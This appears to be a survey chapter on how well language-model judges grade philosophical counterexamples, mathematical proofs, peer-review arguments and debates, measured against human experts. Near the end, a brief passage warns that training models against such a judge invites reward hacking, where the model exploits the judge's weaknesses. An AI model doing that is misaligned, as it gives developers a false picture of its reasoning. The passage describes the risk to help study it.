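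Philosophers often test a definition by looking for a counterexample, a case the definition gets wrong. If someone defines a game as an activity done for fun, a critic can point to a professional poker player who is not enjoying herself but is still playing a game. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had Claude Opus 4.5 repeatedly find counterexamples to definitions of 20 concepts and revise the definitions. The two researchers and three philosophy graduate students then judged whether 60 of the counterexamples were valid, and Opus 4.5 judged the same 60.

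On average, the people accepted 32% of the counterexamples, while Opus accepted 60%. Each of the five people's verdicts can be paired with Opus's verdict on the same counterexample, which gives 300 pairs:

| | Opus accepts | Opus rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person accepts** | 84 | 12 | 96 |
| **Person rejects** | 96 | 108 | 204 |
| **Total** | 180 | 120 | 300 |

Opus accepted 84 of the 96 counterexamples that people accepted, but also almost half of those that people rejected. This resembles the lower threshold that Cai and colleagues found in judges that had read a plausible explanation. Opus judged 36% of all 1,200 counterexamples from its own runs to be valid, and Drucker and Mahowald treat such figures as upper limits on what people would accept.

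This difference does not show up in the usual agreement statistics. Kappa between two people ranged from 0.10 to 0.38, and between Opus and the majority verdict it was 0.42. A majority vote cancels out individual mistakes, so it is fairer to compare Opus with each person separately. Those kappas ranged from 0.23 to 0.46 and averaged 0.33, compared with an average of 0.27 between two people. Opus therefore agreed with people at least as well as they agreed with each other, yet it accepted nearly twice as many counterexamples as they did. Replacing a human grader with Opus because of its kappa would make the grading much more lenient.

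People disagreed here for some of the same reasons as the LMCA raters. One definition of "accuse" was "to say someone did something wrong", and the counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three of the five people accepted the counterexample. One thought that the mother was making an accusation and that the definition covered it. The fifth found the definition ambiguous, because it could mean either saying that someone did something that is in fact wrong or saying that what they did was wrong.

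In another case, the counterexample to a definition of a game was children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Four of the five people rejected it because they thought make-believe without rules is not a game, and the fifth thought it plausibly is one. Opus accepted it on the ground that developmental psychologists, game theorists and ordinary speakers all classify make-believe as a game. This verdict is not absurd, because ordinary usage is evidence of what a word means. But Opus had also written the counterexample. If a model misclassifies what counts as a game, the same error may lead it both to write a counterexample and to accept it. Two copies of a model can share such an error, so checking one with the other will not reveal it.

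Written reasons can help show whether a judgment reflects insight, taste or error. When everyone rejected a counterexample about rural neighbours who live two miles apart, both the people and Opus argued that what counts as close depends on the place. Their agreement looks like insight because they gave the same good reason. But in general, Opus quoted clauses of the definition and proposed refinements, while people often wrote only a brief verdict such as "classic!" or "seems totally fine". LMCA has the same limitation on a larger scale, since few of its expert ratings come with written comments. Experts would have to write down their reasons before anyone could measure how often a model gives the right score for the right reason.

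## How do human graders and automated judges compare when there is a right answer?

Mathematical proofs test a judge more conclusively than disputed philosophical questions, where experts can only compare ratings. A step in a proof either follows from what came before or it doesn't, so a judge that accepts a proof with an invalid step has made a mistake.

Graders can still disagree about how much detail a proof needs. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from university mathematics, includes a problem about a network in which every set of exactly half the points has many neighbours. A proof can safely apply this assumption to a larger set, because the larger set contains a set of exactly half the points and has at least as many neighbours. Under the marking rubric, a proof that does this gets 0.9 out of 1 if the writer evidently knew why it works,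 and 0.75 if the writer seems to think the assumption itself covers larger sets. The pass mark is 0.9, so the verdict depends on a guess about what the writer understood.

Automated judges also disagree about such gaps. Another problem asked for two bounds on the nth prime. One solution relied on a textbook result linking two ways of counting primes, which it called standard but didn't prove. Claude Opus 4.5 treated the missing proof as a minor gap and gave the solution 0.9, while GPT-5.2 Pro gave it 0.5.

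### University-level proofs

Gonzalez and colleagues collected 272 problems in ten fields, at the level of late undergraduate and early graduate courses, and had five models write a proof for each. Forty-eight people with doctoral-level training spent more than 1,000 hours marking the proofs. Two experts marked each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Seven automated judges then marked the same proofs, using both the experts' rubric and one that set the standards of an undergraduate course and penalised advanced theorems used without derivation.

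The table gives the judges' errors under the course rubric, measured against the experts' verdicts.

| Judge | Share it passed of the proofs experts failed | Share it failed of the proofs experts passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 34.4% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 16.1% |
| Grok 4 | 39.4% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.1% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.5% | 7.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 59.5% | 6.3% |
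| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.1% | 3.4% |

Every judge was much more likely to pass a bad proof than to fail a good one. Some of the failures in the last column may also be correct under the stricter course rubric, which the experts did not use. When the judges used the experts' rubric, GPT-5.2 Pro still passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%.

A judge's overall pass rate can be close to the experts' despite these errors. Under the experts' rubric, DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of proofs, closer to the experts' 67.7% than any other judge's rate. But it passed 39.6% of the proofs the experts had failed and failed 12.3% of those they had passed. In 1,000 proofs, that would mean about 128 wrong passes and 83 wrong fails, which mostly cancel out in the overall pass rate.

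Some submissions contained no proof because the model had timed out, leaving only a restatement of the problem and an error message. The experts gave these 0, but GPT-5.2 Pro repeatedly gave them 0.25 or 0.5, in one case with the explanation that the credit was for the problem context and formatting. These marks are too low to count as passes, but they would matter to anyone who used the scores to train a model.

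Whether the judges scored higher or lower than the experts depended on the field. In combinatorics, Llama's average score was 0.36 above the experts' and Qwen's was 0.30 above. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 was 0.14 below the experts and Grok 4 was 0.15 below. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the experts accepted unstated routine steps in complex analysis, whereas the judges penalized them. The complex analysis figures may rest on very few problems, however. In the team's check for solutions online, only six of the 214 problems it could classify were in that field.

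Part of the difference between fields could arise even if a judge applied the same standards everywhere. For example, a judge might pass 40% of faulty proofs and fail 10% of sound ones in every field. If 90 of 100 proofs in a field are sound, it will pass 81 of those and 4 of the faulty ones, 85 in all, and look slightly strict. If only 30 are sound, it will pass 27 of those and 28 of the faulty ones, 55 in all, and look very lenient. The models did well in complex analysis and badly in combinatorics, so this effect would push the results in the direction that Gonzalez and colleagues found. It is probably too small to explain all of a 0.15 drop in the average score.

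### Student proofs

*When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, also February 2026) found that an automated judge was too strict. The study used 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question in an undergraduate course on economics and computing. One graduate teaching assistant, one undergraduate assistant and a system based on OpenAI's o3-mini graded each answer. In the system, two copies of the model graded independently and a third chose between them. For each part, the graders picked one of several quality levels from a rubric.

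The two human graders chose the same level for solution quality 86.67% of the time. The model agreed with the graduate assistants 67.33% of the time and with the undergraduates 62.67%. On the last part of the question, the assistants agreed with each other on 93.33% of answers, but the model agreed with the graduates on only 33.33%. Without that part, the gap between 86.67% and 67.33% would shrink from 19 points to 9. Later parts built on earlier ones, so a grader had to decide how far to penalise an early mistake again. With only 30 students, the margins of error are wide, and those for 86.67% and 67.33% overlap.

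Disagreements between the human graders often arose because one had missed an error. When the model disagreed with them, it had often found a real mistake but rated it more serious than they did. It also marked students down for skipping steps the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes for taking a different approach from the instructor's solution.

### Why one study found leniency and the other strictness

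Models tend to write out every step of a proof in a confident, orderly way, even when one of the steps is false, while students leave out what they expect the grader to know. A judge that gives too much weight to explicitness would be lenient with the models and strict with the students. *QEDBench* provides weak evidence for this. Its two most lenient judges, Qwen and Llama, gave slightly higher marks to proofs with more mathematical typesetting (correlations of about 0.16), but GPT-5.2 Pro did not.

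The proportion of sound work may also have differed. If most of the students' answers were basically right, the model had few chances to be too lenient and many to be too strict, like the imaginary judge in the easy field.

In both studies, some of the disagreement was about how many marks to deduct for an error. One *QEDBench* problem asked for a function with a certain property for every value of q except one. GPT-5.2 Pro found that a solution's function failed for all the smaller values, but gave it 0.5 for establishing part of the result, which Gonzalez and colleagues consider very lenient. The teaching assistants' model also found errors, but deducted more for them than the assistants would have. A judge is lenient or strict only relative to particular graders, and a doctoral-level expert checking a model's proof has different expectations from an assistant marking homework.

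The studies also used different judges, and o3-mini is much weaker than GPT-5.2 Pro. To separate these explanations, researchers would need the same judge to grade student-written and model-written proofs of the same problems, and the same experts to mark both sets.

### Hiding the marking scheme

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues tested how automated judges use a marking scheme. They started with good solutions to the official problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors meant to lose a chosen number of marks out of seven, producing a set of 48 correct or flawed solutions. Two experts graded every solution independently. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one mark of each other 85% of the time.

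The study's main statistic is quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a seven-mark difference counts 49 times as much as a one-mark difference. The experts' kappa was 0.76. Each automated judge graded the solutions with a reference solution and marking scheme, and again with neither. The table gives results for six judges, using each judge's most common mark in 16 attempts.

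| Judge | Kappa with scheme and reference | Kappa with neither | Average error with both | Average error with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning on) | 0.65 | 0.49 | +0.10 | −1.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.64 | 0.38 | +0.63 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | +0.98 | −0.56 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 0.51 | +1.35 | −0.25 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.42 | +2.15 | −1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.06 | 0.25 | +3.04 | +1.27 |

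The three judges that did best with the marking scheme got clearly worse without it. Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-8B improved, and the change for GPT-5 mini is too small to mean much with 48 solutions. The experiment removed the reference solution at the same time, so it can't separate the effects of the two.

The grades for one solution suggest how a scheme can harm a weak judge. The experts gave it 0. Without the scheme, Qwen3-8B gave it an average of 0.85, calling it fundamentally flawed and correctly objecting that its central construction did not fit the problem. With the scheme, Qwen gave it an average of 5.75. The scheme offered marks for proving three properties of the correct construction. Qwen apparently used it as a list of phrases to look for, and awarded the marks because the solution claimed the same properties for its own faulty construction.

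On average, the 14 judges that graded under both conditions gave 1.48 marks too many with the scheme and 0.51 too few without it. An appendix to the paper describes the judges as more generous without the scheme, but the paper's tables and its definition of bias contradict this.

### When judges agree with one another

With the scheme, the judges' marks had an average correlation of 0.64 with one another and only 0.50 with the experts' marks. The two experts' marks had a correlation of 0.89, so careless human marking is unlikely to explain the difference. Models that learned from similar text and read the same scheme can easily give credit for the same wrong things. Someone who saw only the judges' marks might take their agreement as a sign of accuracy, though part of it came from shared mistakes.

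Adding judges helps less the more often they make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three judges passes 40% of faulty proofs. All three will pass a given faulty proof 6.4% of the time (0.4³) if their errors are independent, but 40% of the time if they all make the same errors.

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, August 2026) provides data for this comparison. Three cheap open-weight models graded 1,000 solutions to olympiad-style problems, each with access to a reference solution. Human experts had passed 341 of the solutions, with a pass requiring at least six marks out of seven. The panel could pass a proof by majority vote or only if all three models agreed.

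Two measures describe the result. Precision is the share of proofs the panel passed that the experts also passed. Recall is the share of proofs the experts passed that the panel also passed.

| Rule | Precision | Recall | Wrong passes | Wrong fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.744 | 0.912 | about 107 | about 30 |
| All three must pass it | 0.855 | 0.777 | about 45 | about 76 |

Requiring unanimity more than halved the number of bad proofs the panel accepted, but it also more than doubled the number of good proofs it rejected. Both changes were similar in size on 600 solutions that Grayzel had not used when choosing the judges or exploring the rules. Someone selecting proofs to train a model might prefer unanimity, while someone looking for promising proofs to send to a mathematician might prefer a majority vote.

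The 45 remaining wrong passes make up about one in seven of the proofs that the panel passed unanimously. Based on their precision and recall, the three judges individually passed about 10%, 18% and 28% of the proofs that experts had failed. If their errors had been independent, all three would have passed only about three of those 659 proofs. The actual number was roughly 14 times as high. Some of the 45 may be borderline cases or proofs that the human grader marked wrongly, but the excess still suggests that three matching verdicts should not be treated as three independent checks.

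The unanimous panel also did not clearly beat its best member, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The panel matched the experts' pass-fail decisions 87.9% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone matched them 87.3% of the time, a difference well within the margin of error. Grayzel had predicted that unanimity would win outright on the 600 unused solutions, but reports that it only tied. All these results depend on the judges having a correct solution to compare with, so they may not hold for new problems.

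### Saying what the error is

A judge can reject a faulty proof for the wrong reason and still get full credit on a pass-fail test. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) therefore provides five datasets in which experts marked or explained the errors. The datasets cover medicine, science and mathematics, programming, law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language with a formal grammar. Models had to classify a piece of reasoning as flawed or not and then identify any flaw. Another model checked their explanations against the experts'.

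Some models were much better at noticing that a solution was flawed than at saying why. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o noticed flawed solutions about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, but was clearly worse at explaining the flaws.

People found the medical questions very difficult. Recchia and colleagues chose most of them from exam questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, and asked clinicians to assess its answers. The clinicians could look things up and took a median of 29 minutes per question. On the 222 questions with a reliable answer, a single clinician's verdict was right only 57.7% of the time, and almost all the models did better. Calling every answer flawed would have scored 72%. The clinicians accepted about 56% of the flawed answers, more than most of the automated judges in *QEDBench* did, though the tasks are too different to compare directly.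 Some of the mistakes may be due to national differences in medical practice, since most of the clinicians were British and the exam was American.

In Lojban, by contrast, experts classified 92.3% of sentences correctly, and every model scored well below that. The models date from early 2025 or before, so we can infer little from either comparison about the best judges of late 2026.

The programming data also contain bad reasoning behind right answers. GPT-4 wrote arguments about whether 648 programs worked, and reviewers found problems in 323 of the arguments that reached the correct verdict. When Recchia and colleagues tested human experts on flawed arguments with correct verdicts, the experts' account of what was wrong matched the reference explanation only 26.4% of the time. The figure was 59.6% on a wider set that included arguments with wrong verdicts. Part of the difficulty is that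 one argument can have several faults, and two competent reviewers may pick different ones, so a low score may mean that the judge found another real error.

### Proofs checked by machine

Mathematicians can avoid relying on a grader's opinion of each step by writing the proof in a formal language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results by fixed rules. The kernel doesn't allow even routine steps to be skipped, so the writer must supply every detail or use software that fills it in. If the kernel accepts the proof and nobody has added an extra axiom, the formal conclusion is guaranteed to follow, a guarantee that no automated judge reading ordinary prose can offer.

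The guarantee covers only the statement as typed. Suppose a student wants to prove that there are infinitely many primes. A correct formal version is "for every number n, there is a prime greater than n". If the student instead writes "for every prime p, there is a number greater than p", Lean will accept a one-line proof, since p + 1 is always greater than p. That proof is valid but doesn't show that there are infinitely many primes, and a person has to notice that the student formalized the wrong statement.

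Definitions need the same care, because a formal definition can differ from the usual one in ways that are easy to miss. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because that number system has no negatives. Anyone grading an existing written proof also has to check that the formal version matches the original, since translation software can correct an error without flagging it.

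The classification of finite simple groups is an extreme case of a proof too long for any one reader to check. The theorem lists every finite simple group, and these are the basic components of all finite groups, much as primes are the components of whole numbers. The published proof is about 15,000 pages long. Specialists announced in the early 1980s that it was complete, but the part on quasithin groups had a serious gap. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed it in 2004 with a proof of more than 1,000 pages. Mathematicians have also found and fixed smaller errors in the published arguments.

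Those errors had survived expert review, so a human verdict is an imperfect standard even in mathematics. With a complete formal proof of the classification, readers would not have to check 15,000 pages of reasoning, but they would still have to check that its definitions of a simple group and of each group on the list match what mathematicians mean.

Gonzalez and colleagues say that researchers turn to automated judges partly because formalising proofs takes so much work. If AI systems make formalisation much easier, this reason will be weaker, at least in mathematics. Someone who understands the subject will still need to check that the formal statement means what people intended.

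## What makes an automated judge more accurate?

Lean is of little use outside mathematics, so most arguments need a judge that can read prose. Researchers have tried to make these judges more accurate by breaking the task into smaller questions and by training models on better examples.

### Judging one premise at a time

Ryu and colleagues developed the AAR engine partly because people found it hard to score each criticism in a peer review as a whole. A single criticism often contains both true and false statements about the reviewed paper, or depends on an unstated false premise. In early discussions, annotators gave such criticisms very different scores because each person had to decide how much a false premise mattered. Annotators don't have to make that decision when they score each premise separately.

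Fifteen graduate students in AI then spent 244 hours annotating reviews of 40 submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Three students independently scored the factual accuracy of each criticism from 1 to 5. They also scored the premises of each criticism that AAR had reconstructed faithfully, 1,748 premises in all. They judged 15.2% of the reviewers' criticisms to be incorrect or to have a false premise. Language models scored the same criticisms and premises, given the text of the paper.

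The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for finding whatever the annotators had marked as false.

| Judge | One verdict on the whole argument | Each premise separately | Argument fails if any premise is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.218 | 0.370 | 0.481 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.137 | 0.395 | 0.466 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.157 | 0.333 | 0.462 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.146 | 0.167 | 0.298 |

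These figures probably exaggerate the benefit, because the annotators' verdicts also change from column to column. In the last column, an argument counts as faulty if the annotators rejected even one premise, so more arguments are likely to count as faulty, which raises F1 even if the judge is no better. For example, a judge that rejects arguments at random has an F1 of about 0.10 if it and the annotators each reject 10% of them, and about 0.30 if each rejects 30%.

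Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance, improved too. When Ryu and colleagues averaged the premise scores, giving trivial premises less weight, agreement on arguments roughly doubled for three of the judges and rose from 0.12 to 0.40 for Gemini. The method seems to help, although 0.40 is still modest. The annotators did not agree very closely with each other either. Their median Krippendorff's alpha, which is also 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.489.

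Part of the improvement must come from giving people and models the same reconstruction, since their judgments can't then differ over what the reviewer meant. If AAR's reconstruction is wrong, though, they all judge an argument the reviewer didn't make. The annotators guarded against this by skipping any reconstruction they scored below 4 out of 5 for faithfulness. The system would lack this filter if it were run without human help.

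The method also needs premises. Some criticisms were claims with no supporting reason, and none of the eight models in the study had an F1 above 0.24 on these. Ryu and colleagues attribute 36% of the disagreements about them to the claims being value-laden or unsupported. When the criticism was an argument, nearly all the disagreements arose because the model had misunderstood something, reasoned badly, or given the same score as a minority of the annotators.

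Giving Claude Sonnet 4 the authors' reply to the reviewers as additional evidence raised its F1 on arguments from 0.403 to 0.493. It did not improve on reviewers' questions, where it had to decide whether the paper already contained the answer. Ryu and colleagues suspect that the replies also introduced the authors' bias.

*PremiseCheck* (2026) handles value-laden criticism by sorting premises before they are checked. A language model splits each item in a review into one to five premises and labels each as a claim about the paper, a claim about general knowledge or an opinion. Words such as "limited" and "convincing" may appear only in opinions. If a reviewer complains that the experiments are too limited because they leave out a certain dataset, the missing dataset becomes a checkable premise and "too limited" becomes an opinion. The fact-checker then doesn't have to judge the opinion.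 But the reviewed paper's authors may admit that they left out the dataset and deny that it matters, and then the whole dispute is about the opinion.

### Learning to reconstruct arguments

Ryu and colleagues tested whether models benefit from learning to reconstruct arguments before training on a particular task. They trained models on Arguinas, the dataset of GAAR's reconstructions, to read an argument and list its premises and conclusion. They then trained these models on the task and compared them with models trained only on the task.

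The experiments used seven tasks. In one, the model decides whether an argument about civil procedure is correct, and its score is the average of its F1 scores for correct and incorrect arguments, on a scale of 0 to 100. Another, ReClor, tests logical reasoning about short passages and is scored by the percentage of right answers. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, starting from a version that had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

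| Training before the task | Legal arguments | ReClor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.70 | 84.48 |
| Texts of the Arguinas arguments only | 57.89 | 83.70 |
| Free-form analyses of the arguments | 56.36 | 84.30 |
| Betz and Richardson's synthetic arguments | 61.63 | 84.70 |
| Dalvi and colleagues' entailment trees | 61.24 | 84.05 |
| Arguinas reconstructions | 62.87 | 85.43 |

Training on Arguinas raised the legal score by 8.2 points. Training on the same arguments without the reconstructions raised it by only 3.2, so the reconstructions helped beyond exposure to argumentative prose. The free-form analyses, which another model wrote at about the same length as the reconstructions, helped less. But the two older datasets, one of template-generated arguments and the other of school science, did almost as well as Arguinas. Most of the legal gain therefore seems to come from practice at laying out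 premises and conclusions, whatever the subject.

On ReClor the gain was less than a point. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more, rising from 74.13 to 78.98, but it reached 78.28 after training on the argument texts alone, so reconstruction added very little.

Ryu and colleagues also trained two models that could already follow instructions to reconstruct arguments, this time without further training on the tasks themselves. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved slightly on legal arguments, from 60.19 to 61.67, and more on ReClor, from 69.40 to 73.05. Qwen3-4B-Instruct got worse on legal arguments, falling from 65.42 to 61.75, and its ReClor score barely changed. Before this training, it had scored higher on legal arguments than the larger Qwen3-8B did after all of its training. Training on reconstruction evidently helps a model that starts out weak at a task, but it can reduce some of a stronger model's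 existing ability.

The choice of training examples also matters. Adding fallacious arguments to the training data lowered the average score on four of the tasks, so Ryu and colleagues left these arguments out of the main experiments. They attribute the drop to how few fallacies the tasks contain. But finding fallacies is much of the work of judging soundness, and a model that had learned to expect competent arguments could do well on these tasks and still miss a hasty generalisation.

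Other results also suggest that training works best when the examples resemble the task. Training on long arguments or on arguments with nine or more premises lowered the scores, probably because most of the test arguments were short. Examples with many implicit premises worked best for a task that asks which unstated premise an argument needs, while examples with few worked best for ReClor, where most premises are stated. Quality mattered too, since reconstructions that GAAR produced before any feedback on faithfulness gave smaller gains than its final ones.

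### Ranking arguments by attack and defence

A debate may contain dozens of arguments, and a judge that reads them all and ranks them has to weigh every reply at once. Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, give the model a much smaller task and leave the ranking to a formula. The model reads two arguments at a time and scores, from 0 to 1, how strongly one attacks the other. After it has done this for every pair in both directions, the formula calculates a strength for each argument:

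sⱼ = (1 + β Σₖ Dₖⱼ sₖ) / (1 + α Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ sᵢ)

Here sⱼ is the strength of argument j, Wᵢⱼ is how strongly argument i attacks it, and Dₖⱼ is how strongly argument k defends it. Attacks from strong arguments lower sⱼ more than attacks from weak ones. In the main experiments, the software calculates defence from the model's attack scores instead of having the model score it directly. An argument defends j by attacking one of j's attackers, so the software multiplies the two attack scores along each such path and adds the products. α and β set the weight of attack and defence, and Misra and colleagues use 1 and 0.6.

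One argument is that cameras reduced accidents on Mill Road. The councillor objects that a bypass opened in the same month, and the resident replies that the bypass opened a year later. Suppose a model scores the objection's attack on the argument at 0.8 and the reply's attack on the objection at 0.9.

- **The resident's reply** has no attackers or defenders, so its strength is 1.
- **The bypass objection** has a strength of 1 / (1 + 0.9 × 1), or about 0.53.
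- **The cameras argument** has a defender, because the reply attacks the objection. The strength of that defence is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The argument's own strength is (1 + 0.6 × 0.72 × 1) / (1 + 0.8 × 0.53), or about 1.01.

Without the reply, the cameras argument would have a strength of 1 / (1 + 0.8), or about 0.56. With it, the argument scores slightly higher than the reply itself, which nobody attacked, so this formula can rank an argument whose objection was answered above one that never faced an objection. The cameras argument is still poor, since it infers a cause from the order of two events, but the formula ranks it first because nobody in the debate pointed out that flaw.

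In a real debate, arguments attack one another in circles, so no argument's strength can be calculated before the others. The software sets every strength to 1, then repeatedly recalculates them all, moving each one 90% of the way to its new value, until they stop changing. Misra and colleagues prove that this process settles on a single set of strengths if α and β are small enough, but the values in their main experiments are too large for the proof to apply.

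To test whether judges agree more with this method, researchers had five models write 7,000 arguments on 50 debating motions and six other models judge them. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of argument pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Method | Arguments written independently | Turn-by-turn debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge ranks all the arguments directly | 0.337 | 0.309 |
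| The same, with a definition of what to rank | 0.393 | 0.064 |
| GRASP | 0.623 | 0.626 |

When judges ranked the arguments directly, two judges put about a third of the pairs in opposite orders. With GRASP, that fell to 19%. For example, GRASP ranked an argument for requiring police to get a warrant before a search first when it used the attack scores from any of five judges, and second when it used the sixth judge's. When judges ranked the arguments in that debate directly, five of them placed the same argument anywhere from 5th to 20th out of 20.

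Misra and colleagues compared the rankings with human opinion, because higher agreement does not show that the rankings are better. They took 5,717 online debates in which voters had said which side was more convincing, added up the strengths of each side's arguments, and predicted that the side with the higher total had won. The prediction was right 49.3% of the time. The side opposing the motion won 59% of the full set of 6,967 debates from which they drew these, so always guessing that side would have done better. The difference between the two sides' totals had a correlation of −0.009 with the margin in the votes.

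Misra and colleagues conclude that GRASP measures "structural sufficiency" rather than persuasiveness. Structural sufficiency is how well an argument withstands the attacks that other arguments in the debate actually make. This may be right, but a score that measured nothing useful would also have been unrelated to the votes. The test was not very good either, because the attack scores came from a small model trained to detect contradictions instead of the six judges. Showing that the rankings reflect structural sufficiency would require people to rate how well arguments had survived attack, and Misra and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence of this kind.

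A method that rewards arguments for escaping attack will sometimes reward irrelevant ones, as one of the paper's own examples shows. The motion was to give young people's votes more weight, and the argument was that secure blockchain platforms could handle the weighted votes. All six judges' attack scores put it in the top three of 40 arguments, but the same judges ranked it between 17th and 39th when they read the whole debate. It had 17 attackers, but their average strength was only 0.17. Few people on either side would bother to dispute that a computer can count weighted votes, and that doesn't show the votes should be weighted.

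GRASP also takes many model calls, since 40 arguments need 1,560 attack scores. Bąba and Chudziak suggest a way to use fewer calls when checking argument graphs. A simple program would check every graph, a solver would check those that passed, a language model would review only the uncertain cases, and a person would settle whatever was left. They have not yet built the solver stage or tested the whole arrangement.

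### Learning from expert ratings

The most direct way to make a judge agree with experts is to train it on their ratings. The usual LMCA procedure makes this difficult because the model writes out its reasoning before giving a rating. Training it to reason better would require experts to write example answers, and few of the ratings in LMCA include even a comment. The written reasoning also varies from run to run, so a stable rating takes several runs.

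*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* avoids both problems by asking the judge for a single digit from 0 to 9 with no reasoning. Before a language model writes anything, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The rating is the average of the ten digits, weighted by their probabilities, so it is the same every time. If the model gives 5 a probability of 20%, 6 a probability of 50% and 7 a probability of 30%, the rating is 0.2 × 5 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 7 = 6.1.

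Training then adjusts the model until its probabilities fit the expert's rating. It would not be enough to make the average match. A model could get an average of 4.5 by giving 0 and 9 a probability of 50% each, which would mean that it thought the critique was either worthless or perfect. The team therefore sets a target for the whole set of probabilities, in the shape of a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on the expert's rating μ:

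qₖ ∝ exp(−(k − μ)² / 2σ²)

Here qₖ is the target probability for digit k, and σ sets the width of the curve. With a rating of 6 and a σ of 1, for example, the target is about 40% for 6, 24% each for 5 and 7, and 5% each for 4 and 8. The training loss is the cross-entropy, −Σ qₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the model's probability for digit k. It is large when the model gives almost no probability to digits near the expert's rating. It penalizes a near miss much less than a distant one, which makes sense because the expert is also unsure of the exact number.

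The team trained Qwen 3.6-27B in this way on five different training and test splits of the data, and it improved on the test critiques every time. On average it closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, and it often matched the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the improvement came from no longer overrating worthless critiques.

The team trained these models for three epochs, or three passes through the training data. They later trained a model for twelve epochs on one of the five divisions. The table shows the ranking error on the test critiques, in English and in Mandarin translation.

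| Length of training | Error in English | Error in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1106 | 0.0980 |
| Three epochs | 0.0758 | 0.0835 |
| Twelve epochs | 0.0532 | 0.0547 |

The longer training used 262 critiques and more than halved the error in English and cut it by 44% in Mandarin. Such a large improvement from so little data suggests that the model could already detect much of what the expert looked for but was not using it. However, the result comes from one of five divisions of the data, and the other four might have given smaller gains.

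The trained model also kept its advantage on reworded critiques. In Mandarin, it did worse than the untrained model on two of the five divisions after three epochs, but the twelve-epoch result suggests the training had been too short. The model may still have learned Emery Cooper's taste in objections, which would carry over to reworded and translated critiques.

The team hopes developers will eventually use such judges to train models to write better arguments, but expects training to push those models toward exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of reasoning better, a problem known as reward hacking. The rewording test offers little reassurance, because nobody reworded the critiques to fool the judge. Training would in effect test thousands of ways to raise a model's score and reinforce whatever worked.

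Expert ratings can also help even when the model isn't trained on them. Cooper and colleagues (2025) report that a model can rate a new critique fairly accurately if it first sees the rubric and the expert's ratings of other critiques of the same position. They found that rated examples made models reason much more thoroughly, which prevented some mistakes like Opus 4's verdict on the critique about Aunt Dahlia, but not all.

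### Longer reasoning

More reasoning does not clearly make a judge more accurate. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models that differed mainly in whether they did extra "thinking" before they answered. The extra thinking lowered the ranking error in six pairs, raised it in three and left it unchanged in one. Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. All the differences were smaller than the margin of error on a typical score, about 0.02.

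The researchers' best guess was that developers mostly train this kind of thinking on mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers, and that the skill does not carry over to philosophy.

In the 2026 test for *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.8's error by 23%, from 0.0651 to 0.0501, and Qwen 3.6-27B's by 8%. Opus may have benefited more because it is a much stronger model, and because the newest models reason better about such questions than 2025 models did.

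But the two tests compared different things. In the 2025 test, even the models without extra thinking wrote out an analysis before giving their ratings, as Opus 4 did with the critique about Aunt Dahlia. The 2026 test compared written reasoning with none. Perhaps some reasoning helps and a lot more adds little. The 2026 test was also small, and the team gives no margin of error for it.

If the problem is that models learn to reason only about mathematics and code, developers could train them to reason about judging. *J1* does this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different lines of reasoning and training reinforces those that end in the right verdict. Its 32-billion-parameter judge outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini and o3 on tests of judging. The method needs verdicts that software can mark as right or wrong, and *J1* converts questions without checkable answers into that form.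 For a disputed philosophical argument, though, somebody first has to decide which verdict is right. A judge can also reason at length and still reach the wrong verdict. Cai and colleagues found that plausible explanations misled judges even when they reasoned before answering.

### Consistency as a signal

When nobody knows the right answer, researchers can still check a model's answers for contradictions. Suppose a model estimates a 30% chance that fish feel pain, and a separate copy of it estimates a 40% chance that both fish and insects feel pain. At least one figure must be wrong, because two claims together can't be more probable than either one alone.

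ACCoRD, the benchmark that Cooper and colleagues built on this idea, has nearly 14,000 such tests of 18 types. Each asks for probabilities or an order of preference. A language model wrote the tests, and the team personally checked and approved the 567 that count towards the Conceptual Reasoning Index. Cooper and colleagues argue that people should not by default trust a model's reasoning about a set of questions on which it contradicts itself.

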